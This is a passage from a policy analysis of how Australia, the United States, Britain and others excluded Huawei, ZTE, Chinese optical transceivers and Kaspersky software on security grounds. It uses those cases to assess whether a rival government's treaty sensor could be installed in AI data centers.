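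Gilding answered that an operator could keep the old separation only by giving up most of what 5G was for. He conceded that many networks then sold as 5G were little more than new radios at the edge, but he was thinking about mature networks. Much of this disagreement is about timing. The 2018 guidance predicted that the distinction would disappear "over time". Nearly seven years later, guidance from the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (2025), the government office that now oversees these rules, still described it as disappearing over time. That suggests Levy was right about the networks operators were about to build. But Australia was choosing suppliers whose equipment might stay in use for a generation, so it had less reason to expect the separation to last.

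The argument about core and edge may also matter less than both sides assumed. The intelligence official told Hartcher that the main danger was that Beijing could have equipment switched off, stopping sewage pumps, water supplies and public transport that relied on the network. The official was less concerned about the interception of phone calls, which had also been a problem with 3G and 4G. Cutting off service does not require access to the core. Gilding acknowledged that anyone with access to the radio network can do it, and that 4G networks already carried this risk. Encryption can keep messages private and reveal whether someone has altered them, but it can't keep a mast running. With 5G, more of the country's services would stop working if the network failed.

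An analog treaty sensor reads no data, which is a real advantage for a host worried about espionage. But a host that mostly fears a shutdown would care more about whether the sensor could interrupt the power supply it measures.

### The objection that nobody had shown misuse

Hawes (2022), a law professor at the University of Technology Sydney, makes the fullest case against the decision. He argues that no public investigation has found Huawei helping China to spy, not even the British one, which examined the equipment most closely. He also cites a 2019 *Los Angeles Times* investigation in which American intelligence officials privately admitted that they had no hard evidence for the most damning claims. Huawei told Reuters that nobody had ever asked it to cooperate with spying and that it would refuse if asked.

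The most specific allegation against Huawei came in December 2021, more than three years after the decision. Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies among Huawei's technicians had installed a malicious software update at a major Australian phone company in 2012. The update supposedly sent data to China for a few days and then deleted itself. Hawes gives good reasons to doubt the report. Investigators found only fragments of the code and pieced together the rest from informants and intercepted conversations. Telstra had never installed Huawei equipment in its networks, and Optus and TPG denied any breach. Bloomberg also found no evidence that Huawei's leaders knew of the attack. The story may be true, but the evidence for it is too weak to justify a ban on its own.

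Turnbull presented the exclusion as a hedge against a future in which China became hostile. He described a threat as a combination of capability and intent. Capability can take decades to build, but intent "can change in a heartbeat", so past good behavior is little guide to whether that will happen. China's 2017 law requires organizations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, and Turnbull thought it laughable that Huawei would refuse an order from the Communist Party.

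Hawes disputes that last step. He points out that Chinese companies, including state-owned ones, regularly resist Party policies that threaten their business. Oxford Law Blogs' *The National Security Risks Over Huawei and its 5G Network* adds that the law should not in theory reach Huawei's investments abroad, though it notes concern that Beijing would apply it to them in practice. These points are fair for ordinary commercial disputes but less reassuring for a military crisis, when Beijing would want the order obeyed far more and a company would find it much harder to refuse. Even Hawes accepts that keeping Huawei out of 5G "may be prudent", but he objects that it gives a false sense of security, because criminals and foreign states also break into networks that contain no Huawei equipment.

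A harder problem for the government is that a test based on legal exposure alone would exclude too many suppliers. Botton and Lee-Makiyama observe that American law also gives intelligence agencies broad powers to obtain data from American companies. They conclude that such a test is really about the foreign government, and that no vendor can resolve distrust between governments. This explains Mitchell's frustration, since Huawei could rewrite its software but could not stop being subject to Chinese law. Australia used similar reasoning in 2025 when it ordered Kaspersky's software off government systems.

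The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre says there is still no list of banned vendors or countries. It accepts that some exposure to foreign direction through the supply chain "may be unavoidable" because a few companies dominate the market for certain components, but it expects operators to reduce such risks as far as they can. Operators may therefore be able to use another company's base station that contains a Chinese-made part, even where they could not use a Chinese company's base station.

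### A rival's sensor under the same test

A sensor built by a rival government's contractor could not pass this test as written, because the contractor would be subject to its government's orders and inspecting the device would not change that. An agreement could make some of those orders lawful in Australia, such as an instruction to report power readings, but a secret order to spy or sabotage would still conflict with Australian law. The guidance covers only 5G networks, so it would not itself keep a sensor out of a data center. A government that applied the same reasoning to data centers would need either a different builder or an exception. A company from a country the host trusted could build the sensor to a design both sides had examined, although the inspecting side would then have to authenticate a device it had not built. If the rival's contractor had to build it, the directorate's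 analysis suggests that an exception would require, at a minimum, that the maker have no update channel and no staff on site, and that nobody outside be able to send the device commands. Australian engineers would still have to rule out hidden functions in the design. The directorate judged that too difficult for 5G equipment, but it might be possible for a device as simple as a power meter.

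## The United States: from Huawei and ZTE to parts inside AI data centers

In October 2012, six years before Congress passed its main ban, the House Intelligence Committee rejected inspection as a remedy in its report on Huawei and ZTE. Both companies had proposed letting independent experts test their products, and Huawei already had such an arrangement in Banbury. The committee replied that nobody could find every flaw in such complex products, least of all one that a clever insider had planted, and that a poor evaluation could give buyers false confidence. It recommended keeping both companies out of sensitive government systems, even as suppliers of component parts, and urged private companies to buy elsewhere. The public version of the report contained no proof that either company had spied for China. The committee relied on their links to the Chinese state and on what it considered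 evasive answers.

### Section 889

Congress turned much of this advice into law in August 2018, in Section 889 of that year's defense authorization act. Since August 2019, the section has barred federal agencies from buying telecommunications equipment from Huawei or ZTE. It also covers cameras and radios from three other Chinese companies, Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, when buyers use them for public safety, to guard government buildings or critical infrastructure, or for other national security purposes. The defense secretary can extend the ban to similar equipment from any company that the secretary reasonably believes the Chinese government owns, controls or is otherwise connected to.

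A second prohibition, which took effect in August 2020, bars agencies from contracting with a company that uses covered equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system, even one unrelated to the company's government work. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell computing to federal agencies, so a single Huawei device that was an essential part of a system in one of their data centers could put that business at risk. The prohibition applies whether or not anyone has found a fault in the device.

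Both prohibitions exempt equipment that can neither direct users' traffic nor make its contents visible. Until August 2022, agency heads could also grant waivers to contractors that submitted a plan for phasing out the equipment. The Director of National Intelligence can still waive the rules, with no fixed deadline, when this serves national security. In August 2020, the Defense Department got a waiver of several weeks to keep buying low-risk goods and services.

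### The Covered List and the import gate

Private companies without federal contracts could still buy what they liked. Congress dealt with them through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks and most devices that emit radio energy. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act (March 2020, according to National Law Review) required the FCC to keep a public list, called the Covered List, of communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. That summer the FCC (2020) barred phone companies from spending a major federal subsidy on Huawei or ZTE products.

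The FCC adds an entry to the list when Congress, the Commerce Department or a national security body makes a specific finding, and does not make the security judgments itself. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), a law firm's guide to the list, explains that the FCC must act on such a finding.

A listing can keep equipment off the US market because most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them. The agency uses authorization to prevent radio interference, but in 2021 Congress ordered it to refuse covered equipment as well. According to the background section of the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), the agency did this in 2022. It refused all telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and it refused products from Hikvision,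 Dahua and Hytera for the security uses in Section 889.

Models that the FCC had already approved remained legal, which left a large gap. An order that took effect on December 26, 2025 lets the agency stop further imports and sales of covered models it approved earlier, but it must start a separate procedure to do so, and owners may keep using the ones they have (FCC, 2025). Morrison Foerster noted in August that older approved models in the product categories added in 2026 could still enter the country.

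Removing equipment already in use proved much harder. The FCC (2021) required phone companies to remove it if they accepted federal replacement money or received certain subsidies. In December 2020, Congress set aside $1.9 billion for the replacement program, mostly for small carriers. The FCC approved $4.98 billion in costs, so at first it could pay less than 40 percent of each claim. Four years after the original funding, Congress let the agency borrow the missing $3.08 billion.

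Cignal AI, a market research firm, estimates the value of all the Huawei equipment ever deployed in the United States at only about $150 million. The replacement bill is not directly comparable, because it also covers ZTE's products, new equipment and labor. But the difference helps explain why officials would rather stop a supplier early than remove it later.

### Everything made abroad

Until December 2025, each entry on the Covered List named a company or its services. The FCC then began listing whole types of product made in any foreign country, starting that month with drones and their critical parts. It added routers in March 2026, and power inverters and advanced robots in July. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026), written for the think tank CSIS, examines this change. Morrison Foerster observes that the product entries apply to every country on paper but are widely understood to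 target China.

Under Australia's rules, a company from a trusted country could build a treaty sensor. An American category listing would rule this out, because it would apply to Swiss and Japanese devices as well as Chinese ones. No category so far includes monitoring devices for data centers.

Inverters are the closest comparison to a power sensor. They convert the direct current from solar panels and batteries into alternating current for the grid, and many can send data to their makers and receive commands. Officials feared that someone could use this connection to disrupt the power supply. Just over three weeks after the listing, the FCC (2026) changed it on instructions from the Department of War, formerly the Defense Department. The revised entry clarifies that an Ethernet cable is as risky as a Wi-Fi link. It also drops inverters that cannot connect to the grid, because any harm they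 caused would stay local and the owner could usually manage it.

That exemption is encouraging for a meter that stores its readings inside the building and has no outside link. It would help less with a sensor that sent readings to the inspecting side over a wire, or with a sensor model installed beside so many chips that a fault shared by every unit would be a national problem.

The same revision gives a reason to doubt some of the stated security findings. The Department of War cleared foreign-made inverters that qualify for a manufacturing tax credit, reasoning that Congress and the president had decided to treat them as domestic. The credit excludes products made with material help from certain prohibited foreign entities, so the decision has some security logic. But qualifying for a tax credit does not make a device safer, and the exemption looks partly like industrial policy.

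### Chips inside other companies' products

Under this system, the FCC could still authorize another company's product with a Huawei chip in it. All three commissioners voted to change that on July 22, 2026, according to an FCC (2026) press release. The agency will now refuse to authorize a communications device with a "logic-bearing" part from a company on the Covered List if it would have refused the same device from that company.

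The FCC (2026) defined such a part as any physical component that uses digital techniques and generates timing pulses at more than 9,000 cycles a second. Almost any modern chip runs at least a thousand times faster. The definition also covers components that use radio energy to process data. It excludes wires, connectors, resistors, housings and plain battery cells, because nobody can program them. The agency reasoned that a chip maker could hide functions beneath the device's operating system, where antivirus software does not scan and a software patch may not reach.

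CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, wanted to limit the rule to parts that can route or read users' data, as Section 889 does. The FCC refused, arguing that a compromised chip could lie dormant for years before being triggered, or could produce power spikes that cut off communications without touching any data. This weakens the case for accepting analog sensors, because the FCC's rule covers listed companies' chips in communications equipment even if they read no data.

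The rule still leaves designers some options. A coil that senses the current in a power cable is a passive part, but the electronics that digitize and store its signal are not. A Chinese factory could make the coil, and a supplier that the United States trusts could make the electronics. The inspecting side would then have to authenticate the electronics.

Some commenters wanted the FCC to bar parts from every company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, whether or not it was on the list. The agency declined for now, finding too little support in the record, but reserved the right to return to the idea. It left out software and firmware for similar reasons and because enforcement would be difficult, but has asked for comments on including them. American law in 2026 therefore does not treat every Chinese chip as a threat, although it is moving in that direction.

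### The draft ban on optical transceivers

On August 4, 2026, Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese optical transceivers. Optical transceivers are small modules that plug into a server, router or switch at each end of a fiber-optic cable and convert electrical signals into light and back. Large data centers can need millions of them. Officials worry that Beijing could use the modules to steal data, install malware or disrupt service, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), a Reuters story.

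The Commerce Department had already worked on a rule for data centers. A 2019 executive order lets it block technology purchases that pose undue risks to national security, a power it used against Kaspersky in 2024. Cignal AI, citing Reuters, notes that the department shelved several import restrictions after the October 2025 trade truce with China, including one on Chinese data center equipment. Officials either thought the risk could wait or were willing to accept it in exchange for something else, and both possibilities suggest that concern about Chinese hardware in data centers is negotiable. The FCC has since taken over much of this work. In *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept*, the lawyer Jeydel thinks the FCC's activity raises serious questions about the future of Commerce's supply-chain office.

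#### How much of the market is Chinese

Estimates of the Chinese share run from just over half to nearly two-thirds, in large part because they count different things. Martindale (2026), in *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*, gives 56 percent of the world market. The research firm Counterpoint puts it at nearly two-thirds. 권 (2026), in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*, a Korean news report, explains that this figure counts units shipped in 2025, and that Chinese companies took about 60 percent of the revenue from transceivers for data communications. Cignal AI also estimates roughly 60 percent of revenue, but for a somewhat wider group of optical components, and 51 percent for the three companies a ban would hit most directly.

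The largest supplier, Zhongji Innolight, had 34 percent of that revenue in the first quarter of 2026, or $2.6 billion. Applied Optoelectronics, an American competitor, had $81 million. Cignal AI estimates that Innolight does more than 60 percent of its business with the big American cloud companies. Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* quotes a source as saying, "Nobody is building [transceivers] in the U.S. at this point at any volume."

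#### The case against a ban

Microsoft had 35 American data centers under construction in November and another 134 planned. It was one of several companies that met White House officials to warn about supply, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The Information Technology Industry Council, a lobbying group, wrote to the FCC on August 13 asking it not to list transceivers. John Miller, its general counsel, argued that AI chips companies had already bought could sit idle for lack of modules to connect them. Stanciuc (2026) reports a similar warning from Counterpoint in *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*. Counterpoint expects higher costs and less use of expensive AI chips. These companies have an interest in cheap parts, but the market figures support their warnings.

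Cignal AI also argues that transceivers pose no real security risk because they don't store or analyze data and have no management connection to the outside. The equipment they plug into controls them. Many large operators also encrypt traffic before it reaches the module, so a transceiver built to spy would capture only scrambled data.

This is convincing about bulk theft but less so about sabotage. A module could shut down when a hidden timer runs out or a rare pattern appears in the traffic, and encryption would not prevent that. David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the FCC in a filing on the component rule that attackers could exploit transceivers and other digital parts, and that the danger was especially great in data centers. No public account of the draft describes anyone finding a backdoor in a Chinese transceiver.

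#### Where the draft stands

The transceiver ban is still a draft. 권 reported that the equipment rules the FCC had completed by September did not single out transceivers. Those rules could still apply to transceivers from a company already on the Covered List, such as Huawei, but Innolight was not on that list. In June, the Pentagon had added Innolight to a separate list of Chinese military companies, which limits what government contractors can buy from Innolight.

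In November the FCC was still working on the ban and had not discussed it publicly. Two of Reuters' sources said officials were considering a ban only on modules that carry at least 3.2 terabits per second. Factories will not make these in large numbers until 2028, and data centers will not install them widely until 2029. This threshold would give American suppliers time to expand and would not cover today's Chinese modules. Some members of Congress want faster action. A bipartisan group introduced a bill in September to keep Chinese transceivers out of sensitive government systems, and the House Select Committee on China urged the FCC to proceed with its own ban.

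If officials choose that threshold, American AI companies will keep running their data centers on millions of parts that the government suspects a rival could use against them. The United States evidently accepts that risk when avoiding it would slow its own AI industry. The government would accept foreign sensors on the same terms only if an AI agreement offered something of comparable value.

#### Taps on the same links

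A network tap between racks would sit on the same fiber links as these transceivers. In one simple design, a passive glass splitter sends some of the light to a recorder, which reads it with its own transceiver. The objections to a Chinese transceiver apply more strongly to that recorder, because it stores data and the host could not rely on encryption to protect the traffic.

The splitter, by contrast, has no digital parts, so the FCC's component rule would not cover it and an engineer could check it fairly easily. The United States might accept a Chinese splitter with an American recorder attached, but China would then have to authenticate the recorder.

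### A Chinese-built sensor under American law

If China sent a treaty sensor for installation in an American company's data center, the outcome would depend on who made the sensor and what it did.

| Rule | Would it block the sensor? | Who could make an exception? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 889 | Yes for an essential tap from Huawei, ZTE or another covered company; probably not for a power meter | The Director of National Intelligence |
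| Covered List entries for named companies | Yes for communications equipment from Huawei or ZTE; for some others, only for security uses | Congress, for companies that Section 889 names; otherwise usually the body that made the finding |
| Covered List entries for foreign-made products | Not at present, because no category includes such sensors | The Department of War and, for most categories, Homeland Security |
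| FCC component rule | Yes for a communications device with a listed company's chip, if a listing would block the whole device | Probably the FCC, which adopted the rule under its own powers |
| Commerce Department's supply-chain powers | Only if the department acted against the purchase | The Commerce Department |
| Transceiver draft | Possibly, for a tap that contains new Chinese transceivers | Unknown until the FCC publishes a rule |

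A power meter from an unlisted Chinese company could probably enter the country today if it passed the ordinary radio tests, because most exclusions still depend on the maker's name or on a few product types. But this might not last. Section 889 covers communications equipment from companies that the defense secretary believes have ties to the Chinese government, and a company that built network taps for Beijing's treaty inspectors would plainly have such ties. The government could also list such a company after the first shipment, which would block later models.

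A Chinese camera would have more trouble. Hikvision and Dahua are obvious suppliers, but their listings specifically cover the surveillance of critical infrastructure. A federal appeals court found the FCC's definition of that term too broad in 2024, and the agency adopted a narrower one in July 2026. Information technology is still one of the critical sectors that guide the definition, so a large AI data center could well count as critical infrastructure. The FCC can approve other products from these companies if they submit a plan to prevent sales for forbidden uses, but that would not help with a camera meant to watch a data center.

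The federal government could try to avoid the FCC's authorization rules by owning the sensors itself, since the Communications Act exempts devices for government use from them. It would then have to comply with Section 889 as a buyer.

### What the waivers show

The waivers granted so far fall into two groups. In the first, the Department of War or Homeland Security finds a particular product safe enough, and the FCC takes it off the list, usually for a limited period. The FCC's examples include routers from Netgear, Adtran and Amazon and drones from several smaller companies. *Covered List Roundup*, from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports the first such exception for a robot. None of the companies in the FCC's examples is Chinese. The process mostly helps American and allied companies whose products the broad categories cover along with those of their Chinese competitors, so it provides little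 evidence of how officials would treat a device from Beijing.

The FCC grants the second kind itself, to keep existing equipment working. Owners of foreign-made drones and routers can receive software updates until 2029, because unpatched security flaws would harm them. Makers of some home routers can also substitute hardware parts for a year to deal with shortages. The agency therefore allowed updates to equipment it considers a national security risk. This was reasonable for millions of home routers that would otherwise go unrepaired, but the makers of a treaty sensor should not count on the same treatment.

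The exceptions do show that the executive branch can move quickly without Congress. It rewrote the inverter entry in about three weeks. A president who wanted an AI agreement could get a conditional approval for a sensor just as fast, and could ask the Director of National Intelligence for a waiver of Section 889. But a later president could easily let those approvals lapse. China would probably want a commitment that was harder to withdraw, since it would be giving American inspectors access to its own data centers in return.

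### Whether Congress would have to act

If a company not on the FCC's Covered List made simple power meters and data center operators volunteered to install them, the executive branch could probably use its existing powers to handle the remaining obstacles through approvals and waivers. Using an unlisted maker would avoid the hardest legal problem, since the FCC cannot simply exempt Huawei from a ban that Congress ordered.

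An agreement that required taps in every large data center would almost certainly need legislation. A president cannot override an act of Congress by signing an executive agreement with another country. A treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate has the same rank as a statute, and if the two conflict, the later one prevails. But courts apply a treaty directly only if it is written to work without further legislation, and a treaty that put devices in private buildings would need detailed rules about access, trade secrets and compensation. Congress passed a separate law to set such rules in 1998, after the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors visit private chemical plants.

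Congress would have to pass a law to make unwilling companies accept sensors, and it could write exemptions from Section 889 and the Covered List into the same bill. Finding the votes would be much harder than drafting the exemptions. The House Select Committee on China has objected to a Pentagon-listed company "wiring America's data centers" with parts that American companies chose to buy, and its members would now have to vote on letting in devices designed to report to Beijing.

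## Kaspersky: software excluded despite offers of inspection

In June 2024, the Commerce Department used its supply-chain powers to ban a product for the first time, according to *Growing Technology Supply Chain Risks*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The product was antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Moscow-based company. Kaspersky had offered to let an outside reviewer read its code and block any update before it reached an American computer. The department banned the software anyway because its concerns went beyond hidden code.

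### Why antivirus software is a hard case

Antivirus software has to search a computer's files for malicious programs and stop them, even when they try to hide. It therefore runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can reach everything on the machine, and so can whoever controls the software. Britain's NCSC warned in 2017 that a hostile state could use an antivirus product to extract highly sensitive information from a network, according to Digital Health's *NCSC issues new guidelines warning against Russian anti-virus products*.

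The software also sends Kaspersky information about suspicious files and programs for analysis if the customer takes part in the Kaspersky Security Network, a function built into the products. Kaspersky decides what counts as suspicious by writing threat indicators, which are proprietary and can change daily. The Commerce Department warned in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), which sets out the ban, that the company could use these indicators to search customers' computers for sensitive material. An indicator written to detect a new virus works much like one written to find documents that mention a weapons program.

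Updates also bring new material onto users' computers. Antivirus companies often send out new signatures, the patterns the software uses to recognize malware, every day, according to Zero Day's *New Government Ban on Kaspersky Would Prevent Company from Updating Malware Signatures*. Kaspersky also changes the program itself from time to time. An inspector's approval would therefore go out of date almost immediately.

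The company could not remove these functions without ruining the product, because antivirus software has to read files to find malware and receive updates to recognize new threats. Britain's safeguards for Huawei equipment, such as encrypting traffic before it crossed the network, would not have helped much either, because antivirus software runs on the computer where people open and edit their files unencrypted.

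### From government computers to the whole market

In May 2017 Senator Marco Rubio asked the heads of six American intelligence agencies whether they would install Kaspersky software on their own computers, and all six said no. Judge Tatel recounts this and other 2017 hearings in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018). On September 13 the Department of Homeland Security ordered most federal agencies to remove the company's products. The order (CISA, *BOD 17-01*) gave them 30 days to find the software and 60 days to write a removal plan, and required them to start removing it after 90 days.

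Jeanette Manfra, an assistant secretary at the department, told Congress that some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, that Russian law could compel the company to help, and that antivirus software had broad access to the computers it ran on. Another witness testified that Russia might not need the company's cooperation, because its surveillance laws let it monitor Russian networks.

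The directive did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, or national security systems, which fall outside the department's authority. Congress closed both gaps in December 2017, in Section 1634 of the annual defense act. From October 2018, no part of the federal government could use any hardware, software or service that Kaspersky had developed or provided, even in part. The FCC added Kaspersky to its Covered List in March 2022.

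Private companies and households could still buy the software. The Justice Department asked Commerce to look into those sales in August 2021, and the review took almost three years. Commerce subpoenaed Kaspersky, met with it twice in 2022 and sent it a proposed ban in October 2023. Kaspersky replied in January 2024 with objections and proposed safeguards. The final ban stopped new sales on July 20, 2024. From September 29, it also stopped resale, updates and the operation of the Kaspersky Security Network in the United States.

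The ban cut off updates to Kaspersky's software, which would soon make it much less useful, but did not order private users to delete it. One of the Commerce Department's objections to Kaspersky was that Russia could leave Americans exposed by withholding updates, and the ban left anyone who kept the software past the deadline exposed in the same way. The FCC later let foreign routers keep receiving updates, but Commerce saw Kaspersky's updates as one of the main dangers.

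The department still allowed Kaspersky to sell purely informational or educational threat intelligence, training and consulting services. American companies can therefore buy its research on hackers, even though their government believes Russia can command the firm. A written report can mislead its readers, but it doesn't give Kaspersky access to their computers. The exemption suggests that the department cared more about what a product could access than about who made it.

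### What Commerce thought Russia could do

The department's case began with Russia's jurisdiction over Kaspersky. A Russian company owns the rights to the software, and much of its design and development takes place in Russia. Eugene Kaspersky, the founder, majority owner and chief executive, lives there. Russian law requires companies to assist the Federal Security Service (FSB), the main successor to the KGB, and the company did not dispute that it had to comply with the agency's requests. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Kaspersky Lab Products Expose US Users’ Data to Russian Intelligence Collection* (2023), the FSB can legally direct the company to hand over user data, modify its software and search customers' computers.

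Commerce then considered what Kaspersky could give Russia. Kaspersky's engineers know the software's weaknesses and could exploit them. They could also alter the program on a customer's machine to send data to servers in Russia or servers accessible from there. Kaspersky answered that its staff in Russia saw only data that was aggregated or could not be traced to an individual. Commerce pointed to Kaspersky's license agreements, which listed device identifiers, locations and user registration details among the data the software collected. It thought these could be enough to identify someone.

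The company could use updates to harm selected customers, either by sending them malware or by delaying the signature that would have protected them from someone else's malware. A delayed signature would be very hard to detect because it would look like an ordinary miss, which all antivirus products sometimes have.

The department also warned that Kaspersky could help Russian hackers without tampering with its software. Kaspersky learns which programs its customers run by scanning their computers, and its researchers often learn of flaws in other companies' software before the public does. It could give the hackers a list of vulnerable computers and the means of breaking into them. Inspectors could read all of Kaspersky's code without finding any sign of this.

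The department considered the software's effectiveness irrelevant. It accepted that a product could make individual customers safer and still make the country less safe if Russia could use it against the United States whenever it chose.

### What Kaspersky offered

Kaspersky had been trying to answer such objections since 2017, when it launched its Global Transparency Initiative. Meyer (2018) reported that the company planned to move its software "assembly line" and much of its data processing to Zurich, where an outside organization would review the source code and monitor employees' access to customers' data. By November 2020, Kaspersky had finished moving the processing and storage of threat data for users in the United States, Canada, the European Union and parts of Asia.

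Governments and customers can now examine Kaspersky's source code, updates and detection rules at the company's 13 Transparency Centers, none of which is in North America. They can also compile the software from the source code themselves, a step that took HCSEC years with Huawei's code. Outside auditors check the controls that protect the development of the antivirus databases.

Its proposal to Commerce went further. Kaspersky's *A shield of trust*, published a month after the ban, describes these measures:

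- People under American jurisdiction, or that of a close ally, would have ultimate control over American users' data. Local teams would analyze malware and write signatures.
- An independent reviewer would check the data the company collected, to make sure that it contained nothing personal and served only to detect threats.
- A reviewer who reported to a local regulator would examine new code and signatures. In the strictest version, nothing would reach customers until the reviewer had approved and signed it.
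- The reviewer would get the full history of the source code and a copy of Kaspersky's build tools and settings, and could check each shipped version against the code.

In theory, a reviewer who built and signed every update would address many of the concerns British and Australian officials had about inspecting Huawei's code.

### Why the department refused

Kaspersky wrote that the department had "simply ignored" its proposal. The department said it had considered each measure separately and in combination, but it put the detailed analysis in an appendix that it withheld to protect business secrets. Outsiders can judge only the summary, in which the department answers some of the company's offers much better than others.

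The summary is persuasive on jurisdiction. Kaspersky's suggested changes to its American operations and staff would still have let employees in Russia and elsewhere log in to its systems remotely. The same problem limits the value of the Swiss servers, because Russian intelligence can order engineers in Moscow to use whatever remote access they have.

The department's answer on withheld updates is also strong. A reviewer who can veto harmful signatures still can't release one that the company never wrote. Local malware analysts might have filled some of the gaps, though they would still have depended on a product that Kaspersky controlled. Reviewing updates before release would also have delayed customers' protection against new malware. Kaspersky's proposal allowed for lighter reviews that would not delay updates or would cover only some components, but these would have made it easier for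 something harmful to get through.

The summary is less convincing about data collection. The department objected that Kaspersky's leaders could change its internal privacy policies at any time. This is a good argument against relying on those policies, but the company had also offered an outside reviewer. The department's remaining objection was that engineers, who wrote most of the source code outside the United States, could design vulnerabilities into it. A deliberate flaw can look exactly like an honest mistake, and a reviewer would have to find every flaw.

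The department also wrote that none of the proposed measures was "completely effective" against the risk to Americans' data. No safeguard for complex software could meet that standard, and an American antivirus product would fail it too. Elsewhere in the document the department used a milder standard, whether a measure was sufficient, so it is hard to tell how strict it was. If it required complete effectiveness, Kaspersky was right to suspect that no offer would have been enough.

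The ban was easier to impose because most American customers could easily switch to another antivirus company, whereas operators of AI data centers have few alternatives to Chinese optical transceivers. Kaspersky called the decision "digital protectionism", and its American competitors did stand to gain. But the department left the company's research and training business alone, which it would have had less reason to do if it were trying to protect domestic firms.

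### How much proof a preventive ban needs

Kaspersky has maintained that nobody has proved any wrongdoing by the company. When it challenged the directive in December 2017, Kaspersky (2017) said the government had relied on "media reports, rumor and unsubstantiated allegations". After the 2024 ban, Kaspersky (2024) said the Commerce Department had acted on "theoretical concerns" and the geopolitical climate without fully evaluating the company's products.

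The public evidence mostly supports the company on this point. Manfra told Congress in November 2017 that the government had no conclusive evidence that Kaspersky had helped anyone breach a federal system. The Commerce Department's public findings describe what Russia could do with the software and cite no case in which Russia did it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence did assert that former Russian intelligence officers at the company share identifying client data with current officers, but its one-page document gives no example or source, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

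American law did not require proof of misconduct. Manfra wrote in her testimony that the department had found a "known or reasonably suspected" security risk, the legal standard for such a directive. Kaspersky then sued over both the directive and the statute. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2018) dismissed both suits in the first ruling in the case, reasoning that the security of government networks depends on quick preventive action against perceived threats.

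On appeal, Kaspersky argued that Section 1634 was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or company without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. The appeals court mainly considered whether the burden on Kaspersky was so far out of proportion to the stated security purpose that Congress must have meant to punish the company. In November 2018 it ruled that the burden was not. Tatel wrote that there was a "not insignificant probability" that the products could have compromised federal systems, that the harm could have been great, and that Congress did not have to "wait patiently for those threats to cause empirically provable consequences".

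Kaspersky had suggested less severe options, but the court did not think Congress's failure to choose them showed an intent to punish. A ban with an expiry date would have protected federal computers less well. Letting agencies use the software if Kaspersky left Russia would have replaced one heavy burden with another. The ordinary process for excluding contractors would have blocked new contracts but left the installed software in place. Kaspersky also objected that other security companies did business in Russia. The court answered that Congress could start with the company that experts had warned about.

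The ruling does not show that Kaspersky was dangerous. The case ended before trial, and the court used the hearings only as a record of what Congress had heard, without deciding whether it was true. The court did not rule on the directive's merits because striking the directive down would not have helped Kaspersky while the statute stood. It also emphasized that the government was only choosing what to run on its own computers and that everyone else remained free to buy the software, a freedom the Commerce Department ended in 2024.

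A host that weighed risks this way would need very little proof to reject a treaty sensor. The harm from losing the weights of a leading AI model could be enormous, so even a small chance of theft might justify a refusal. A supplier's clean record would do little to reassure the host, and the inspecting side would do better to offer a device that could not do much harm.

### Narrower measures in Britain, Germany and Australia

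Other governments had similar fears but mostly did less about them. In December 2017 Ciaran Martin, the head of Britain's NCSC, advised government departments not to choose a Russian antivirus company where Russian access to the information would threaten national security. According to SecurityWeek's *UK Warns Against Gov Use of Russia-based AV Companies*, this meant in practice systems that handled material classified SECRET or above, and he did not extend the advice to the wider public sector. Flood (2017) quotes the NCSC as saying that it was discussing with Kaspersky a framework "that we and others can independently verify". Britain was already inspecting Huawei's code, and it evidently thought something similar might work for antivirus software outside its most secret systems.

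Governments became more wary of Russian software after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The NCSC still had no evidence that Russia intended to turn commercial products against British interests, but it added that "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", as Insurance Journal (2022) reported. It asked more organizations to reconsider their use of Russian technology, including the rest of the public sector, suppliers of critical infrastructure and anyone providing services to Ukraine, according to ACCA's *Use of Russian technology products and services*. That March, Germany warned Kaspersky's customers that the software posed a serious risk but did not ban it, and Italy said its public authorities should replace antivirus products linked to Russia. These governments had not announced any new flaw in the software, but their estimate of what Russia might do had changed,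 as Turnbull had said could happen with China.

Australia waited until February 21, 2025, to order federal government bodies to remove Kaspersky's products and web services and prevent new installations, with a deadline in April, according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* (2025). Stephanie Foster, the department's secretary, objected to the company's "extensive collection of user data" and to the risk of extrajudicial directions from a foreign government, according to The Record's *Australia bans government use of Kaspersky software over Russian espionage concerns*. The risk of such directions was essentially the test that Australia had applied to 5G suppliers in 2018, but the Kaspersky order covered only government systems. The South Australian Government's *SACSF Ruling 5 Kaspersky Lab, Inc. products and services*, which applied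 to state agencies, left out personal devices and other manufacturers' products that contained Kaspersky code. The first American directive had also left out products containing Kaspersky code.

Of these governments, only the United States closed its private market to the software, though China has also issued orders against foreign security products. The others focused on their own computers and on organizations that Russia would most want to attack. A large AI data center would probably be one of those organizations even if a private company owned it, so these narrower measures are weaker evidence that states would accept treaty sensors than they first appear.

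### A sensor without updates or an outside connection

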